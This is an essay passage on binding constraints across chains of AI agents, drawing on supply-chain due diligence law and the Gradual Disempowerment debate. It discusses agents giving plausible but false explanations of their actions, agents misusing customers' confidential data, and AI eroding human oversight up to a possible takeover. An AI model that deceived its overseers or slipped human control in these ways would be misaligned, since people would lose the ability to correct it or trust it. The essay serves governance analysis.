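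Suppliers may renegotiate a flow-down clause at every tier, but software can copy an instruction word for word through any number of handoffs. Agents lose many constraints because developers let each agent rewrite the message. Developers could prevent part of this loss by having agents copy constraints exactly, except where a constraint is itself private.

Enforcement can also come before the harm. *Overlaying Governance* treats delegation as a contract between a person and an agent, and software evaluates the contract continuously while the agent works. A permission can expire at a set time or require approval from several people. By contrast, a supply contract is usually enforced only after someone discovers a breach.

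According to Srinivasan (2026), systems with several agents currently lack a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff. Someone who sues over the resulting harm will therefore find it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused it, and the court will have no evidence for dividing the blame. Srinivasan points to automated trading and networks of connected devices, where attempts to trace the cause of spreading failures have repeatedly fallen short, and concludes that developers must build tracing in from the start.

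A phone brand would struggle to buy a mine, a smelter and a component factory, but the publisher can get all four of its agents from one AI company because copying an agent costs little. Tomašev and colleagues apply an economic theory that explains why firms exist by comparing the cost of delegating work inside a firm with the cost of outside contracts. An agent faces a similar choice between doing a task itself, giving it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, and hiring a trusted agent or a stranger.

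If a strict constraint makes other companies' agents expensive to monitor, the users who care most about that constraint may prefer agents that all belong to one company. They would then depend heavily on that company's honesty. They also couldn't avoid other companies' agents entirely, since an airline or a hospital will usually bring its own.

### Why they may be harder to bind

ITSCI took months to suspend some exporters, while a delegation chain may exist for less than a minute. Reed and colleagues write that regulators expect a company to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures, and correct them. If an agent recruits others during the task, the company has no fixed chain to examine when it tries to identify the risks. An agent's behavior can also shift as it interacts with other systems, so an agent approved in March may behave differently in June. Reed and colleagues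 conclude that supervision after the event no longer works to manage risk, and that regulators have to act earlier and bring developers and other AI suppliers within the rules.

Blacklists are less useful when agents are easy to replace. A suspended coltan exporter has to set up another company to get a new name, while the owner of a banned agent could create a replacement with a clean record in seconds. A list of banned owners would stay useful for longer, provided every agent had to prove who owned it.

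Translations also don't go through customs. When the US put one parts maker on its forced-labor list, the listing worked quickly because the company's customers knew that the goods had to get through a port. Nobody performs a similar check between a proofreading company and a publisher in another country.

Suppliers have familiar financial motives. Price pressure helped researchers predict which clothing factories would subcontract without permission, and the threat of lost sales can make a supplier act within days. But *AI Agents are not ready* argues that liability can't deter an AI agent, and that AI agents can't fulfill a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Trainers, hosts, application developers and users also all shape an AI agent's behavior, so it doesn't fit the legal model of one principal and one agent.

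Asking an agent for its reasons may not help either. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can be plausible but false. They add that an agent from an outside developer may accept risks its user would not, and that the user may find this hard to notice or correct.

Agents may also comply too readily. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that someone carries out without scrutiny. An AI agent usually complies unless a request clearly breaks one of its rules, so a slight misunderstanding can pass unquestioned through every agent in a long chain. A weaker agent may fail to question a stronger one, a problem that aviation researchers have studied among junior and senior crew.

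One proposed remedy is to build agents that sometimes stop to challenge an instruction or ask a person. Longer chains would be interrupted more often. If each of five agents stops independently on one task in 20, about 23 percent of tasks will be interrupted at least once, and people who delegate to save time may turn the feature off.

On balance, the argument that agents are easier to bind is convincing for chains with one owner, where the same company can keep the logs, rerun the work and enforce permissions. The obstacles are more serious in chains with many owners, because each company controls its own records and can replace its agents. In both kinds of chain, a model's reasons are difficult to read.

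### Would an aligned agent keep the constraint anyway?

Suppliers often ignore a constraint that costs them money. An aligned agent, meaning one that reliably does what someone intends, might keep the constraint without being paid or threatened, depending on whose intentions it follows.

Suppose the proofreading company wants to keep customers' texts to improve its service. The publisher's assistant is perfectly aligned with the publisher and passes on the ban word for word. The proofreading agent is perfectly aligned with its own company, so it checks the translation well and saves the novel. The proofreading company has then broken the publisher's ban even though neither agent malfunctioned.

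Tomašev and colleagues think that most agents today have no hidden agenda of their own, but that in an economy of agents, an agent may act for people, companies or other agents whose aims the delegating agent doesn't know. Kolt argues that even a user's own agent may not be loyal, because private companies build the leading agents for profit. An agent might, for example, use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models.

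One remedy Kolt discusses resembles the Uyghur law. Under a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. This would put the burden on the party with the most information. But an importer has to produce invoices and production records, while an agent could satisfy a weak version of the rule with a convincing but false explanation. The rule would also need to require logs.

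Complete loyalty to the original user would also be wrong for some agents in the chain. When the publisher's assistant negotiates a price, the translation company's agent should represent the translation company. A more workable rule might give every agent a few duties towards everyone in the chain, such as honesty and confidentiality. If agents are aligned with their owners, the owners would have to accept these duties by contract, or the law would have to impose them.

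An agent with ethical values of its own might protect the novel even if the agent's owner objected, but it would first have to know that the publisher wanted the novel protected. If the slang agent receives only three sentences and a question about dialect, its values won't help it recognize that the sentences come from an unpublished novel.

### When every part works and the whole goes wrong

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this concern from single chains to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks power, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

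Kulveit and colleagues argue that large systems such as economies and states serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI takes over that work, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

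Competition discourages human oversight, because a company that keeps close oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Countries face similar pressure from one another. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Changes in one system can also affect others, as when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence laws and public opinion. In the worst case, people could become unable to meet even their basic needs.

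The scenario closest to supply chains is the "production web", which Kulveit and colleagues quote from Critch and Russell. In it, companies automate their operations and prefer to deal with other automated companies because this is faster. Eventually they supply one another in a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Each AI system may still be following its instructions correctly.

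Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss due diligence laws, but the record of those laws suggests how their argument could apply to agents. When companies corrected a problem in their supply chains, they had often learned of it from someone it harmed, such as the unpaid truck driver in Germany who complained to his employer's customers. If agents replace the people along a chain, there may be nobody inside it with a reason to complain. Those harmed may be outside it, like the people on the marketing firm's list, and may never learn which agents were involved.

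### Replies to the disempowerment argument

Several critics doubt that people would lose control if alignment worked. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter finds the scenario implausible if developers can align individual systems at little extra cost, and worries more about a small group using AI to seize power. Another points out that companies generally serve their shareholders, and asks how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power, and the paper needs a concrete story in which everyone loses it.

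One of the paper's authors replied that gradual disempowerment could also make a sudden AI takeover more likely. The author also admitted to having little sense of what the companies they owned shares in were doing, and had the impression that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. This second point is weaker than it looks, since an investor can collect dividends without knowing anything about the company. It is stronger when applied to constraints on a company's conduct, because an investor notices a missing dividend but may never hear about a worker the company failed to pay.

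*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might manage complicated problems better and give people more effective control over the results. It also suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they appear, while a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond.

Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize and fight over AI, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive, so the future could branch or reverse in ways the scenarios leave out.

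The history of supply chain laws partly supports both sides. The laws exist because campaigners and legislators objected to what companies were buying, which fits Jedlička's view. But correcting a policy has taken much longer than noticing that it had gone wrong. By 2018, researchers had published evidence that section 1502 was followed by more violence and by higher infant mortality in some mining villages, yet the law is still in force in December 2026. This shows that people can respond slowly to a gradual problem, but it doesn't show that they would lose the ability to respond.

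Another disagreement is about cooperation. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors says that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, these representatives might not solve problems that require people to act together. The author is unsure, and says this depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or each might try to commit its country to threats before the others could.

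The phone brands faced a problem of this kind in Congo. Each could protect its reputation by leaving, but their combined departure made miners poorer. More capable purchasing agents might have arranged for the brands to keep buying from the peaceful mines. But if each agent had been instructed only to protect its own brand, the brands might have left sooner.
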